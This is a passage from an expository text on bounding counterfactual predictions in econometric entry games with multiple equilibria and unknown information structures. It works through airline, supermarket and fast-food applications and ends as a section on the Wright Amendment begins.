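Kline and Tamer apply the procedure to US domestic air routes in the last quarter of 2023. Ciliberto and Tamer estimated payoffs in the same industry, allowing for multiple equilibria, in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets* (2009). A later section discusses the 2009 paper's prediction about the Wright Amendment, a law that restricted flights from one Dallas airport.

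In the 2024 application, a market is a pair of airports, and the two players are low-cost carriers (such as Southwest and JetBlue) and all other airlines. The payoffs depend on the population of the two cities and on how extensively each group already serves the two airports. The forecasts are for markets between the 25th and 50th percentiles of size. Kline and Tamer remove each group in turn. They also make entry more profitable for one group at a time, raising its payoff by the largest benefit of being in a larger market that their estimates allow.

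The table gives the estimated bounds as percentages of markets.

| Change | No carrier | Low-cost carriers enter | Other airlines enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2–25.9 | 34.8–61.0 | 61.3–89.3 |
| Other airlines removed | 23.6–64.0 | 36.0–76.4 | 0 |
| Low-cost carriers removed | 9.3–34.7 | 0 | 65.3–90.7 |
| Low-cost entry more profitable | 3.0–17.4 | 58.1–84.5 | 58.7–88.9 |
| Other airlines' entry more profitable | 1.4–12.1 | 33.3–60.6 | 85.9–98.2 |
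| Observed | 16.1 | 43.5 | 79.9 |

Even without any counterfactual change, the model allows the share of markets with no carrier to be anywhere from 6.2 to 25.9 percent. Accounting for sampling error widens this range only to 5.4 to 26.1 percent, so more data of the same kind would hardly narrow it.

Kline and Tamer attribute the width of the ranges to both uncertain payoffs and multiple equilibria. For unserved markets, the width must come almost entirely from uncertainty about payoffs. De Paula's result implies that if each group's entry lowers the other's profit, all pure equilibria of a market have the same number of entrants, so multiplicity cannot change whether the market is served. The table uses correlated equilibrium, but Kline and Tamer found practically the same ranges with pure equilibria. Multiplicity can widen the ranges in the last two columns, which concern who enters, but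 the published ranges do not show by how much. An analyst could measure this by computing the bounds separately at each payoff value.

When one group is gone, the other enters wherever it would make a profit, so the equilibrium is unique. The wide ranges in those two rows come only from uncertainty about payoffs, and no assumption about equilibrium selection in the changed game would narrow them.

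Removing the other airlines would leave at least 23.6 percent of markets unserved, compared with the observed 16.1 percent. Allowing for sampling error lowers that minimum to 19.1 percent, which is still above the observed share. The predicted range for removing the low-cost carriers includes the observed share, and Kline and Tamer conclude that the other airlines would replace them on many routes.

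However, if the observed carriers are playing pure equilibria and competition lowers profits, removing the low-cost carriers could not reduce the share of unserved markets to 9.3 percent. A market with no carrier today must be unprofitable for the other airlines even without a rival, so it would stay unserved. Markets that the other airlines serve now would stay profitable for them. The other airlines might or might not enter the 4.0 percent of markets that only low-cost carriers serve now, so the unserved share would end up between 16.1 and 20.1 percent.

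The same reasoning gives 16.1 to 56.6 percent for removing the other airlines, because 40.5 percent of markets have only those airlines. Combining this range with Kline and Tamer's bounds narrows it to 23.6 to 56.6 percent. The improvement comes from using each market's observed outcome directly, rather than only to estimate payoffs. More generally, it is better to bound the change itself than to compare two ranges, because ranges based on the same markets can overlap even when the direction of the effect is known.

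Subsidizing entry by the other airlines would leave at most 12.1 percent of markets unserved, which is below the observed share. The range for low-cost carriers reaches 17.4 percent, but under the same assumptions a subsidy would not make any served market unserved. How many new markets it would bring into service remains unknown.

These figures don't cover fares or the number of airlines on a route. The model treats all low-cost carriers as one decision maker and all other airlines as another, so it cannot distinguish a route with one low-cost carrier from a route with three.

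### Highest and lowest equilibria

Bounds require only the extreme equilibria, so the analyst can compute them without finding every equilibrium, which may be infeasible in a large game. The analyst can find the extreme equilibria quickly if each player gains more from a higher action when others also choose higher actions.

Suppose four shops on a street are each deciding whether to open in the evening, and each open shop attracts customers to the others. If *n* other shops open, shop A earns *n* + 1 from opening, shops B and C each earn *n* − 1.5, and shop D earns *n* − 3.5. A closed shop earns 0.

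The search for the highest equilibrium starts with all four shops open. Shop D loses 0.5 and closes. The other three still make money, so the highest equilibrium has A, B and C open. The search for the lowest starts with all four closed. Shop A opens because it profits even alone, but B and C would each lose 0.5 by joining it, and D would lose more, so the lowest equilibrium has only A open. Every other equilibrium lies between these two. Shop A therefore opens in every equilibrium, B and C open in some but not all, and D opens in none.

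Because the shops reinforce one another, shops either only open or only close during each run. With 100 shops there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of open and closed shops, but each run takes at most 100 rounds of changes. The two extremes bound any outcome that rises with the players' actions, such as the number of shops open, but they may not bound an outcome that can rise or fall with those actions, such as the profit of a bar that gains customers from some shops and loses them to others.

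In entry games, a rival's entry makes entering less attractive. With two firms, the analyst can reverse the order of one firm's actions, so that staying out counts as firm 2's high action. Each firm's high action then encourages the other's, and the two extremes are "only firm 1 enters" and "only firm 2 enters". This does not generally work with three or more competing firms, because reversing the order for one firm does not change how the remaining firms affect each other.

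Jia's *What Happens When Wal-Mart Comes to Town* (2008) uses this kind of structure to study discount chains. Each chain chooses a whole network of stores, and there are far too many possible networks to check one by one. Reguant and Pareschi (2023), in *Bounding Outcomes in Counterfactual Analysis*, explain that Jia focused on the highest-profit equilibria to estimate the payoffs. This selects an equilibrium, whereas bounding an outcome requires finding its minimum and maximum across equilibria. They cite Uetake and Watanabe (2014) as having computed both in an entry game with similar structure, where the data only partly pinned down the payoffs.

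Wang (2024), in *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria*, derives a formula for bounds on the possible outcomes in large games where players' actions reinforce one another. Wang then uses the formula to choose which people a policy should treat, without assuming how equilibrium selection will change.

### Bounding an outcome without finding every equilibrium

Reguant (2016), in *Bounding Equilibria in Counterfactual Analysis*, proposed a method for games without this convenient structure. Let *x* stand for all the players' strategies, *W*(*x*) for the outcome of interest, and *G*(*x*) = 0 for the conditions that an equilibrium must satisfy. The analyst solves

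$$\min_x W(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \max_x W(x), \qquad \text{subject to } G(x) = 0$$

The computer searches for the equilibria with the lowest and highest outcomes and can ignore those in between. But the equilibrium conditions are usually nonlinear, so a standard solver may stop at a local optimum. It would then miss the true extreme and report a range that is too narrow.

Reguant therefore replaces each curve with a surrounding band whose edges are straight line segments. For example, the conditions for an equilibrium in prices often include the term *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is a product's market share. Between shares of 0.2 and 0.3, the curve lies above the straight line joining its endpoints and below its tangents at those endpoints. At a share of 0.25, the true value is 0.1875, and the program allows any value in the band, which runs from 0.185 to 0.19.

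Adding variables that can only be 0 or 1 to record which piece applies turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program. Solvers for these programs can search the whole space and guarantee that they have found the extremes. If they run out of time, they still report a limit that the true extreme cannot exceed, provided they have found at least one solution.

Every true equilibrium satisfies the loosened conditions, so the resulting bounds are valid. Other points may satisfy them too, so the bounds may be wider than necessary. The analyst can tighten the bounds by first bounding each price or market share, then fitting narrower bands over the ranges that remain. This takes computing time, which may grow exponentially with the number of variables.

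Reguant and Pareschi test the method on a market with two firms, where some customers are loyal to each firm and others shop for a low price. When the shoppers are not very sensitive to price, there is one equilibrium, and the bounds on consumer surplus are 5.125 and 5.129. When they are more sensitive, the firms may either compete for them or give up on them and charge loyal customers more, and the bounds widen to 2.15 and 5.62. An ordinary solver that updates prices repeatedly found only the equilibrium at 5.62, which gave no indication that consumer surplus might be less than half as large.

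The bounds can also be wide when there is only one equilibrium, as they were for some levels of price sensitivity. The conditions in the program rule out small profitable price changes but not large ones, so they allowed some prices from which a firm would gain by making a large change. Wide bounds are therefore a reason to look for multiple equilibria but don't prove that they exist.

Uncertain payoffs can make the bounds even looser. Reguant and Pareschi suggest a shortcut in which each equilibrium condition may use any payoff value in the identified set. This needs only one calculation, but the same firm may then have a high cost in one condition and a low cost in another. Repeating the calculation for each payoff value, as Kline and Tamer do, avoids this inconsistency but takes longer.

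### Fewer assumptions about what the analyst cannot see

Many applications assume that the unobserved part of profits follows a particular distribution, such as the normal. In *Counterfactual Identification and Latent Space Enumeration in Discrete Outcome Models*, Gu, Russell and Stringham (2025) show how to avoid this assumption when the observed characteristics take a limited number of values. They divide the possible values of the unobserved terms into a finite number of cells and show that working only with the probabilities of these cells loses no information.

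To see why this works, suppose firm 2's profit from entering also includes an unobserved amount *e*. Without a subsidy, firm 2 enters if *e* is above −1 when firm 1 stays out, or above 2 when firm 1 enters. A subsidy of 1 lowers these thresholds to −2 and 1. The four thresholds divide the values of *e* into five ranges, and within each range firm 2 responds to firm 1 in the same way. A similar term for firm 1 has two thresholds and so three ranges, which makes 15 combinations. Within each combination, the set of pure equilibria without the subsidy doesn't change, and neither does the set with it.

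The analyst does not know the probabilities of the 15 combinations or how often each equilibrium occurs when there are several. But these probabilities must reproduce the outcomes in the data. A linear program finds the lowest and highest entry rates under the subsidy that are consistent with this requirement. The analyst can add assumptions as constraints. Gu and colleagues apply the method to an airline entry game, among other examples. Kline and Tamer point out that Gu and colleagues' method is limited to certain averages of behavior, such as entry rates, while their own also covers outcomes such as profits.

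Lazzati, Quah and Shirai (2023), in *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games*, do not need a formula for the payoffs. In their entry example, they assume only that better market conditions encourage a firm to enter and a rival's entry discourages it. With three possible market conditions and four possible outcomes in each, there are 4³ = 64 patterns of behavior, but the assumptions rule out many of them. For instance, if both firms enter under poor conditions, both must also enter under better ones.

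Lazzati and colleagues find weights on the remaining patterns that reproduce the data. They can then bound the share of markets in which a given outcome is an equilibrium, including markets where the firms played a different equilibrium. An outcome that firms rarely choose could still be an equilibrium in many markets, and it could become common if firms coordinated differently.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

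Critics object that the bounds are often too wide to guide policy. An official told that 23.6 to 64.0 percent of markets would have no carrier may reasonably ask for a more precise prediction. Canen and Song (2019), in *Counterfactual Analysis under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement*, observe that researchers with large identified sets often focus on a particular subset of equilibria, and that this choice can be hard to justify.

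Some decisions do not need a precise figure. If the official would keep the other airlines whenever removing them would leave more markets unserved, the lower bound is enough. Wide bounds can also be a useful warning. In one of Reguant and Pareschi's examples, a market has a single equilibrium with low prices, but a small tax would move it into a range where a high-price equilibrium also exists. The tax might raise prices slightly or sharply, and a forecast based on only one equilibrium could miss that risk.

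If the bounds are too wide for a decision, the analyst can add assumptions one at a time and see how much each narrows them. Reguant and Pareschi do this in a version of the model in which firms learn from experience but can forget. With a fairly high rate of forgetting, the bounds on the average price are 4.90 and 9.93. Assuming that a firm is always better off with lower costs barely changes them. The bounds narrow to 6.75 and 9.51 under the assumption that a firm never sells below cost once it has learned all it can. A reader who doubts this last assumption can use the wider bounds.

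Canen and Song instead narrow the set of payoff values. Among values that fit the data equally well, they favor those whose predictions change less when the selection rule changes slightly. This may give an official a steadier forecast, but there is no evidence in the data that the favored values are closer to the truth.

The objection is strongest when the policy is a small change and the analyst has good records of past play. If firm 2 has served nearly all the contested towns for years, the lower bound of 30 percent still allows for firm 1 taking every one of them after a minor subsidy to firm 2, which most people would consider very unlikely. Ruling it out requires assuming that past selection carries over, and choosing a single number inside the bounds requires a decision rule. Later sections cover both. The bounds also depend on other assumptions. In the entry game, for example, they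 depend on each firm knowing the other's payoffs, and they may be too narrow if it does not.

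## Bounds when the players' information is also unknown

Bounds across equilibria depend on what the analyst assumes the firms know, and few datasets record what firms know. Suppose the government pays firm 2 the subsidy of 2.5 in many towns. In half of them, firm 2 earns 3.5 alone and 0.5 with a rival, as before, so it always enters. In the other half, firm 2 has extra costs of 4 and never enters. Firm 2 knows its own costs, and firm 1 still earns 2 alone and −1 with a rival.

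If firm 1 also knows firm 2's costs, it enters only the half of the towns that firm 2 avoids. If firm 1 knows only that half the towns are of each kind, it expects 2 × 1/2 − 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 from entering, so it enters every town. The equilibrium is unique in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from information.

Firm 1's entry rate can also fall below 50 percent. Suppose it buys market research that flags every town firm 2 will enter, but also flags half of the other towns. Firm 2 enters a flagged town with probability 2/3, so firm 1's expected payoff from entering one is 2 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 0. Firm 1 is therefore indifferent between entering flagged towns and staying out. If it stays out of all of them, it enters only 25 percent of the towns. An analyst who tried only full information and no information would miss this possibility.

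### Covering every information structure

An information structure specifies which signals each player receives and how those signals relate to the payoff state. There are infinitely many information structures, so the analyst cannot solve the game for each one. Bayes correlated equilibrium avoids this problem by extending correlated equilibrium to games where players may not know the payoff state. As before, every player must want to take the action a mediator privately recommends, but the mediator now knows the payoff state.

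Let *φ*(*a*, *w*) be the probability that the payoff state is *w* and the players choose the actions *a*. The obedience condition is

$$\sum_{w}\sum_{a_{-i}}\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i},w)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i},w)\big]\,\varphi(a_i,a_{-i},w)\;\ge\;0$$

for every player *i*, every recommended action *a<sub>i</sub>* and every alternative *a<sub>i</sub>*′. Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is the player's payoff and *a*<sub>−*i*</sub> stands for the other players' actions. The bracket is what the player gains by following the recommendation instead of switching. The condition weights this gain by *φ* and adds it up over the payoff states and the others' actions, because the player sees neither when it chooses. The probabilities must also add up to the right total for each payoff state, which here is 1/2 for each kind of town.

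In the market research example, firm 1 stays out of the half of the towns that firm 2 enters, where staying out saves it 1. It also stays out of another quarter of the towns, where it gives up 2. The sum is 1/2 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 0, so the condition holds with equality.

*Counterfactuals with Latent Information* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2022) builds on a theorem that Bergemann and Morris published in 2016. The theorem shows that the Bayes correlated equilibria are exactly the outcomes that can arise in some equilibrium under some information structure. If an action is a player's best choice after each signal that leads to it, it is also the best choice on average over those signals, which is all that obedience requires. Conversely, if *φ* satisfies obedience, each player's signal can be the recommended action, and following the recommendation is then an equilibrium.

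As with ordinary correlated equilibrium, the conditions are linear in the probabilities and allow any mixture of equilibria, so a linear program can find the bounds without a selection rule. If the analyst is confident that the players have certain information, such as their own costs, these conditions must hold separately for each value of that information, which narrows the bounds.

### Carrying the same information into the new game

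An analyst who solves the changed game from scratch in this way, allowing any information at all, ignores what past behavior implies about the players' information. A player whose choices usually suit the payoff state must know something about it, and one who often chooses badly cannot know it fully. Bergemann and colleagues use both facts and assume that the policy does not change the players' information.

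The method treats the players as if they choose actions in the observed game and the changed game at the same time and receive the sum of the two payoffs. The choices in the two games are linked only through the information behind them. The mediator now recommends two actions to each player, one for each game. Obedience must hold in both games, given both recommendations, and the choices in the observed game must match the data. The prediction is the set of outcomes in the changed game that meet these conditions.

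Their simplest example has one player, a worker deciding whether to take a job. The job is worth either 1 or −1 to the worker, with equal probability, and staying out is worth 0. The analyst observes these frequencies:

| | Job is worth −1 | Job is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker stays out** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **Worker takes the job** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

The worker chooses correctly three quarters of the time and earns 3/8 − 1/8 = 0.25 on average. Suppose a subsidy of 0.25 raises the value of the job to −0.75 or 1.25. The linear program has eight unknowns, one for each combination of old choice, new choice and payoff state, but we can solve it by hand.

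Whenever the worker took the job before, the worker must have thought a gain at least as likely as a loss, and so will take it with the subsidy too. These cases contribute 3/8 × 1.25 − 1/8 × 0.75 = 0.375. Let *g* be the probability that the worker switches from staying out to taking a good job, and *b* the probability of switching to a bad one. The worker's expected payoff, or welfare, is then

$$0.375+1.25g-0.75b$$

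Staying out was the best choice without the subsidy, so workers who switch must have faced at least as many bad jobs as good ones (*b* ≥ *g*). Switching must also be worthwhile with the subsidy, so 1.25*g* − 0.75*b* ≥ 0. Because *b* ≥ *g*, this gain is at most 0.5*g*, and the data limit *g* to 1/8. The switches therefore add between 0 and 0.0625 to welfare, which lies between 0.375 and 0.4375.

The lower value occurs if the worker's only information is a signal that is right 75 percent of the time. The upper value occurs if the worker knows the job's value half the time and has no information the other half.

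Solving the new problem from scratch gives a range of 0.25 to 0.625, which is six times as wide. This range allows for a worker who knows nothing and always takes the job, or one who knows everything and takes only good jobs, though the data rule out both. Solving from scratch also requires obedience only on average over the old choices, whereas the linked problem requires it after each old choice.

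In practice, an analyst may see what a job is worth only when someone takes it. The upper bound then rises to 0.5, because the jobs the worker refused could have been good up to half the time. If the policy were a tax on the job, this missing information would not matter, because a worker who refused the job before the tax would still refuse it.

The analyst can also compare policies directly by holding information fixed across them. A subsidy of 0.3 gives a welfare range of 0.4 to 0.475, which overlaps the range for a subsidy of 0.25. But if the worker has the same information in both cases, she must be better off under the larger subsidy, because the same choices would already give her a higher payoff.

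### An unchanged game with several players

If the policy changes nothing, the predicted welfare of a single decision maker is unique, as Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2021) prove in their *Online Appendix to Counterfactuals with Latent Information*. Welfare cannot fall, because the decision maker could repeat the old choices in the new problem, and it cannot rise, because the decision maker could have made the new choices in the old problem. The choices may still change if the decision maker is indifferent.

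With several players, repeating an old action does not guarantee the old payoff, because the others may act differently. Bergemann and colleagues illustrate this with two firms whose entry costs are independently 0 or 2 with equal probability. A firm that enters earns revenue of 3 if it is alone and 1 if its rival also enters. In the data, each firm enters if and only if its cost is 0, and the firms' expected total profit is 2.

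A high-cost firm would earn 1 if it entered alone and lose 1 if its rival also entered. The rival enters half the time, so a high-cost firm with no information about the rival's cost is indifferent between entering and staying out. Any hint that the rival was less likely to enter would have made the firm enter. High-cost firms never enter in the data, so the analyst can conclude that they know nothing about their rivals' costs.

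But the firms may both have seen a coin toss that they ignored. Suppose they start to use it, so that a high-cost firm 1 enters on heads and a high-cost firm 2 on tails, while low-cost firms always enter. This is also an equilibrium, because a high-cost firm breaks even on average when it enters on its own side of the coin and would lose money by entering on the other. The extra entry reduces low-cost firms' profits, so total profit falls to 1.5. Predicted total profit in the unchanged game therefore ranges from 1.5 to 2.

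A subsidy of 0.5 per entrant gives a range of about 1.83 to 2.33. A tax of 0.5 gives a single prediction of 1.5, because a high-cost firm then expects to lose money if it enters, whatever its high-cost rival does. How much past behavior narrows the forecast therefore depends on both the direction and the size of the policy.

### Removing malls from small Italian towns

In *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information*, Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2020) study whether large shopping malls keep supermarkets out of local markets in Italy. The players are cooperatives, independent Italian groups and French groups, and each either operates in a market or stays out. Magnolfi and Roncoroni assume only that each player knows at least its own payoffs. They then take eight small markets that have a mall but no supermarket and predict what would happen without the mall.

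If every player knows all the others' payoffs, the model predicts that removing the malls would make it more likely that at least two supermarket groups enter. Under the weaker assumption, the effect could be positive or negative. The upper bounds on the probabilities of no entry and of at least two entrants both rise when the mall is removed. An official who relied on the first model could ban malls based on an assumption about information that the data do not establish. *Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures* (Grieco, 2014) also found that restrictive assumptions about information can give qualitatively misleading forecasts for grocery stores.

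Magnolfi and Roncoroni then apply the linked method, arguing that removing a mall plausibly leaves the chains' information about one another unchanged. At the payoff values that best fit the data, this narrows the prediction intervals by 20 percent on average, and by 35 percent for entry by Italian groups. In most of the eight markets, both the lowest and the highest expected number of entrants fall when the mall is removed. Malls may therefore attract supermarkets, but the result doesn't prove it, since both bounds could fall even if the true number rose.

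Better payoff estimates would only partly narrow the intervals. Fixing the payoffs at their best-fitting values narrows them by about 40 percent when the players' information stays the same, and by about 30 percent when it can change. Most of the width therefore comes from unknown information and multiple equilibria.

### Restaurants that can see each other

In the coin toss and market research examples, firms can regret their choices. Firm 1 may enter a town without knowing firm 2's costs, find firm 2 there and lose money. In a long-established market, firm 1 would probably leave. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (Koh, 2022) therefore defines a stricter concept, Bayes stable equilibrium, in which no player wants to change its action after seeing what the others did.

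Formally, the obedience condition must hold for each combination of the others' actions, not just on average. In the subsidized towns at the start of this section, firm 1 would leave any town where it saw firm 2 and enter any town where it did not. Its entry rate would be exactly 50 percent, rather than anywhere from 25 to 100 percent.

Koh applies this to McDonald's and Burger King in 54,940 urban census tracts in the United States. A tract with a McDonald's still has one three years later 95 percent of the time, and a tract with a Burger King still has one 92 percent of the time. This persistence fits the stability requirement, but it could also arise if closing a restaurant is expensive. Koh assumes that such costs are small relative to long-run profits.

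The results depend heavily on what the chains are assumed to know. With no assumption about information, Koh cannot tell whether one chain's presence hurts the other. If both chains are assumed to know at least their own payoffs, no payoff values fit the data. That assumption could be wrong, or the error could be elsewhere in the model. Koh therefore assumes that McDonald's knows its own payoffs and that Burger King may know nothing beyond what it can learn by watching McDonald's. Anecdotal evidence supports this assumption, as rivals have reportedly opened next to McDonald's to take advantage of its market research.

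The policy is to bring supermarkets to 185 food deserts in Mississippi. These are low-income tracts where many residents live more than half a mile from a large grocery store. The table compares predictions under Koh's stability requirement with those under Bayes correlated equilibrium.

| | Observed | Stable, before | Stable, after | Bayes correlated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald's present | 30% | 11–32% | 4–23% | 0–67% |
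| Burger King present | 17% | 0–84% | 0–72% | 0–100% |
| Neither present | 64% | 15–74% | 28–85% | 0–97% |
| Average number of chains | 0.47 | 0.28–1.01 | 0.15–0.79 | 0.03–1.17 |

Under the stability requirement, McDonald's presence would fall from the observed 30 percent to at most 23 percent. Without the requirement, it could more than double. The forecast for Burger King is too wide to be useful with or without the requirement. Koh allows both information and equilibrium selection to change freely after the policy, so linking the games before and after the policy might narrow these ranges.

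### When to hold information fixed

Holding information fixed is easiest to justify when a policy changes profits but not the players' access to information or their incentive to seek it. A small tax or the removal of a mall may qualify. A rule that makes firms publish their costs does not, and neither does a ban on using customer data to set prices, which would leave a seller knowing less. A large subsidy is harder to judge, because it could make market research worth paying for.

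Bergemann and colleagues also allow an intermediate assumption, that players know at least as much as before and possibly more. These are the bounds for the worker with a subsidy of 0.25:

| Information after the subsidy | Worker's welfare | Probability of taking the job |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 0.375–0.4375 | 50–83% |
| At least as much as before | 0.375–0.625 | 30–83% |
| Anything | 0.25–0.625 | 20–100% |

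Under either of the first two assumptions, the subsidy will make the worker better off than the original 0.25. Its cost depends on how often the worker takes the job, so an official budgeting for it faces a wide range of possible costs even if information stays the same.

All three assumptions also hold the frequency of each payoff state fixed. If these frequencies could change freely too, the old data would not be informative about the new game. None of the assumptions restricts equilibrium selection, so the two firms' total profit could fall from 2 to 1.5 without a policy change. Ruling out such a fall requires an assumption about selection, and Canen and Song combine one with Bayes correlated equilibrium.

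## Assuming that the selection rule stays the same after the policy

Bounds across equilibria don't use past evidence of how firms settle on one equilibrium. If the analyst assumes that firms will settle on one the same way after the policy, the range of predictions can shrink to a single number.

The strongest version of this assumption is that the firms always play one specified equilibrium. The weakest is only that firms facing the same payoffs and the same equilibria choose among those equilibria as they did before the policy.

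### Naming the equilibrium

The simplest rule is that players reach the equilibrium that is best for all of them, if there is one. For the four shops deciding whether to open in the evening, this rule predicts that shops A, B and C open. A then earns 3 and B and C earn 0.5 each, whereas if only A opens, it earns 1 and the others earn nothing.

It fails in the entry game because each firm prefers the equilibrium in which only it enters. The analyst then has to favor one firm or use another criterion, such as joint profit, which may not select a single equilibrium either. With the subsidy of 1, for example, total profit is 2 whichever firm enters alone.

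A rule of this kind needs no records of past selection, so an analyst can apply it to payoffs that have never occurred. But the analyst can easily choose the wrong rule. Ciliberto and Tamer suggest estimating the payoffs under the rule and checking whether they fall inside the set of payoffs estimated without assuming any selection rule. If they fall outside, the rule conflicts with the data, unless the model is wrong in some other way. Passing the check shows only that the rule could have held in the observed game.

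### Estimating a rule and carrying it over

Bajari and colleagues estimate the selection rule instead of choosing it. In their example, two players each earn 1 if they coordinate on "top and left" or on "bottom and right", and 0 otherwise. The game also has a mixed equilibrium in which all four combinations are equally likely.

Suppose top-left occurs in 50 percent of the records, bottom-right in 30 percent, and each mismatch in 10 percent. Mismatches happen only in the mixed equilibrium, which produces each of them a quarter of the time, so the players must be in that equilibrium 40 percent of the time. It also accounts for 10 percentage points of each matching outcome's frequency. That leaves 40 percent for the top-left equilibrium and 20 percent for the bottom-right one.

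This works because the payoffs are known and there are only three equilibria. In larger games there can be far more equilibria than frequencies to learn from, and the data then cannot reveal a separate probability for each. Bajari and colleagues therefore let the probability depend on a few traits of the equilibrium:

$$\lambda(\pi)=\frac{\exp(\beta\cdot y(\pi))}{\sum_{\pi'\in E(w)}\exp(\beta\cdot y(\pi'))}$$

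Here *y*(*π*) records whether equilibrium *π* uses pure strategies, whether it is Pareto dominated (another equilibrium is better for the players), and whether it has the highest joint profit. The analyst estimates the weights *β* along with the payoffs. As the weight on joint profit grows, the formula approaches the fixed rule that firms always play the equilibrium with the highest joint profit.

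In the California highway data, contractors were more likely to play an equilibrium if it maximized joint profit and if no other equilibrium dominated it. They also favored equilibria with a higher Nash product, which is the product of the players' gains.

To forecast with the estimated rule, the analyst finds all the equilibria of the changed game, determines their traits and applies the old weights. Suppose that in the entry game, having the highest joint profit triples an equilibrium's relative weight and no other trait matters. Without a subsidy, "only firm 1 enters" has weight 3 and the other two equilibria have weight 1 each, so their probabilities are 60, 20 and 20 percent. Firm 2 then enters with probability 0.2 + 0.2 × 2/3, or about 33 percent.

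A subsidy slightly above 1 makes "only firm 2 enters" the more profitable equilibrium. The 60 percent selection probability then shifts to that equilibrium, and firm 2's entry probability becomes 73 percent. The forecast hardly changes as the subsidy rises from 0 to just under 1, then jumps by 40 points within a few cents. The jump comes entirely from the choice of traits, since the equilibria are almost the same on both sides of it. An analyst who had used the size of the joint profit, and not just whether it was the highest, would have forecast a gradual rise from the same data.

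A policy can also change the selection rule without changing payoffs. Antitrust law forbids the highway contractors to communicate before bidding, and the estimated weights describe how they coordinate under that ban. If a state let them discuss projects beforehand, each contractor's profit from each combination of bids could stay the same, but how they coordinate on who bids could change completely.

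The method can also be slow because it requires finding every equilibrium. Bajari and colleagues report that this could take 20 minutes of computing time for a single game with five players and two actions each.

### Using only markets that already look like the future

Canen and Song work out when an analyst can predict behavior under a policy from markets that already have the conditions the policy will create. The analyst doesn't need a list of traits or equilibria. Economists call this kind of prediction a decomposition method and have long used it where people do not react to one another. It is harder to justify in a game, because a policy gives every player a reason to change strategy in response to the others.

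The main requirement is that if the policy leaves the equilibrium set at a payoff state unchanged, the selection rule at that state also stays the same. A market that the policy moves to a new payoff state may change equilibrium, and it should behave like markets already in that state.

Suppose 1,000 towns are alike except that firm 2 pays a fee of 1 to operate in 600 of them. In every town, firm 1 earns 2 if it operates alone and −1 if firm 2 also operates. Firm 2 earns the same amounts in the towns without the fee, but 1 alone and −2 with a rival in the towns with it. The government plans to abolish the fee in 300 of the 600 towns.

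| | Towns now | Share served by firm 2 | Towns after the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fee** | 600 | 30% | 300 |
| **No fee** | 400 | 60% | 700 |

Firm 2 now serves 180 + 240 = 420 towns, or 42 percent. The analyst keeps the two observed shares and changes only the number of towns of each type, which gives a forecast of 0.3 × 300 + 0.6 × 700 = 510 towns, or 51 percent. Bounds on the entry rate across equilibria would have run from 0 to 100 percent.

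### Why the shortcut gives the equilibrium prediction

Split the payoff state into *x*, the conditions that both the firms and the analyst observe (here, the fee), and *e*, everything else. In markets with public conditions *x*, the observed frequency of outcome *a* is

$$m(x)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\pi\in E(x,e)}\lambda(\pi\mid x,e)\,\pi(a)\;\Big|\;x\Big]$$

This is the earlier forecast formula averaged over what the analyst cannot see. The policy changes *x* to *f*(*x*) and leaves *e* alone. If *λ*\* is the selection rule after the policy, the equilibrium prediction for these markets is

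$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\pi\in E(f(x),e)}\lambda^{*}(\pi\mid f(x),e)\,\pi(a)\;\Big|\;x\Big]$$

The policy works only through *x*, so a market that the policy moves to *f*(*x*) has the same equilibrium set as a market with the same *e* that was already at *f*(*x*). Under invariance, we can therefore replace *λ*\* with *λ*. The resulting expression differs from *m*(*f*(*x*)), the frequency observed in markets that already have the new conditions, only in that it averages over the *e* of markets that start at *x* rather than at *f*(*x*).

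These averages are equal if the unobserved conditions have the same distribution in the two groups. In the example, the towns with and without the fee must be similar in everything else that affects profits, or the analyst must compare only towns that match on recorded characteristics such as income. If the government had waived the fee in towns where firm 2 already owned a good site, the 60 percent would be partly due to those sites, and the forecast of 51 percent would be too high.

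Averaging *m*(*f*(*x*)) over all markets gives the forecast. The observed frequencies already reflect how often the unknown selection rule picks each equilibrium, so the analyst can make this forecast without separating the rule from the payoffs, or even estimating the payoffs.

### Policies that leave the range of the data

The method needs data on markets that already have the new conditions. If some markets will move to conditions that no market has had, Canen and Song bound the prediction. They predict as before for conditions that appear in the data, and allow every possible outcome for the rest.

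Suppose the government also subsidizes firm 2 in 100 of the 300 towns that keep the fee, and no town has ever had such a subsidy. Firm 2 would serve 0.6 × 700 + 0.3 × 200 = 480 of the other 900 towns. It could serve anywhere from none to all of the 100 subsidized towns, so the forecast is that it serves 48 to 58 percent of all 1,000 towns. For an entry rate, the width of these bounds always equals the share of markets whose conditions don't appear in the data. Bounds on profits also require knowing the highest and lowest possible profit.

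Estimated payoffs can narrow the range. If the subsidy is 2.5, firm 2 earns 3.5 alone and 0.5 with a rival, so it enters all 100 towns whatever firm 1 does, and the forecast is exactly 58 percent. An analyst can therefore use observed frequencies for cases the data cover and solve the game only for the rest.

The method can't handle policies that change the set of players or the available actions. If a third firm is added, the old frequencies still describe combinations of two firms' decisions, and reweighting them can't produce frequencies for combinations of three. The set of equilibria also changes, so the invariance assumption implies nothing about the new set. The same limits apply to a merger and to Kline and Tamer's experiment of removing all the low-cost carriers.

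The policy must also change something all the players can see. Canen and Song give an example in which a change to private information makes the method fail. The market with hidden costs from the previous section shows how this can happen. In that market, firm 2 entered only the half of the towns where its costs were low, and firm 1, which knew the proportion but not which towns, entered every town.

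Now suppose a policy cuts the share of high-cost towns to a quarter, and firm 1 knows this. It expects 2 × 1/4 − 1 × 3/4 = −0.25 from entering, so it stays out of every town. In the old records, firm 1 entered every town of both kinds, so an analyst who reweighted those records would forecast an entry rate of 100 percent, when the true rate is 0. The forecast is wrong because firm 1's behavior in each kind of town depended on how common the other kind was. Equilibrium selection does not cause the error, since the equilibrium is unique before and after the policy.

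### The Wright Amendment

The Wright Amendment restricted flights from Love Field, an airport in Dallas. Congress partly repealed it in 2006, and the restriction on long-distance flights ended in 2014. Ciliberto and Tamer had used data collected while the restriction was in force to forecast the effects of a repeal, so economists have a rare chance to compare this kind of forecast with what happened.

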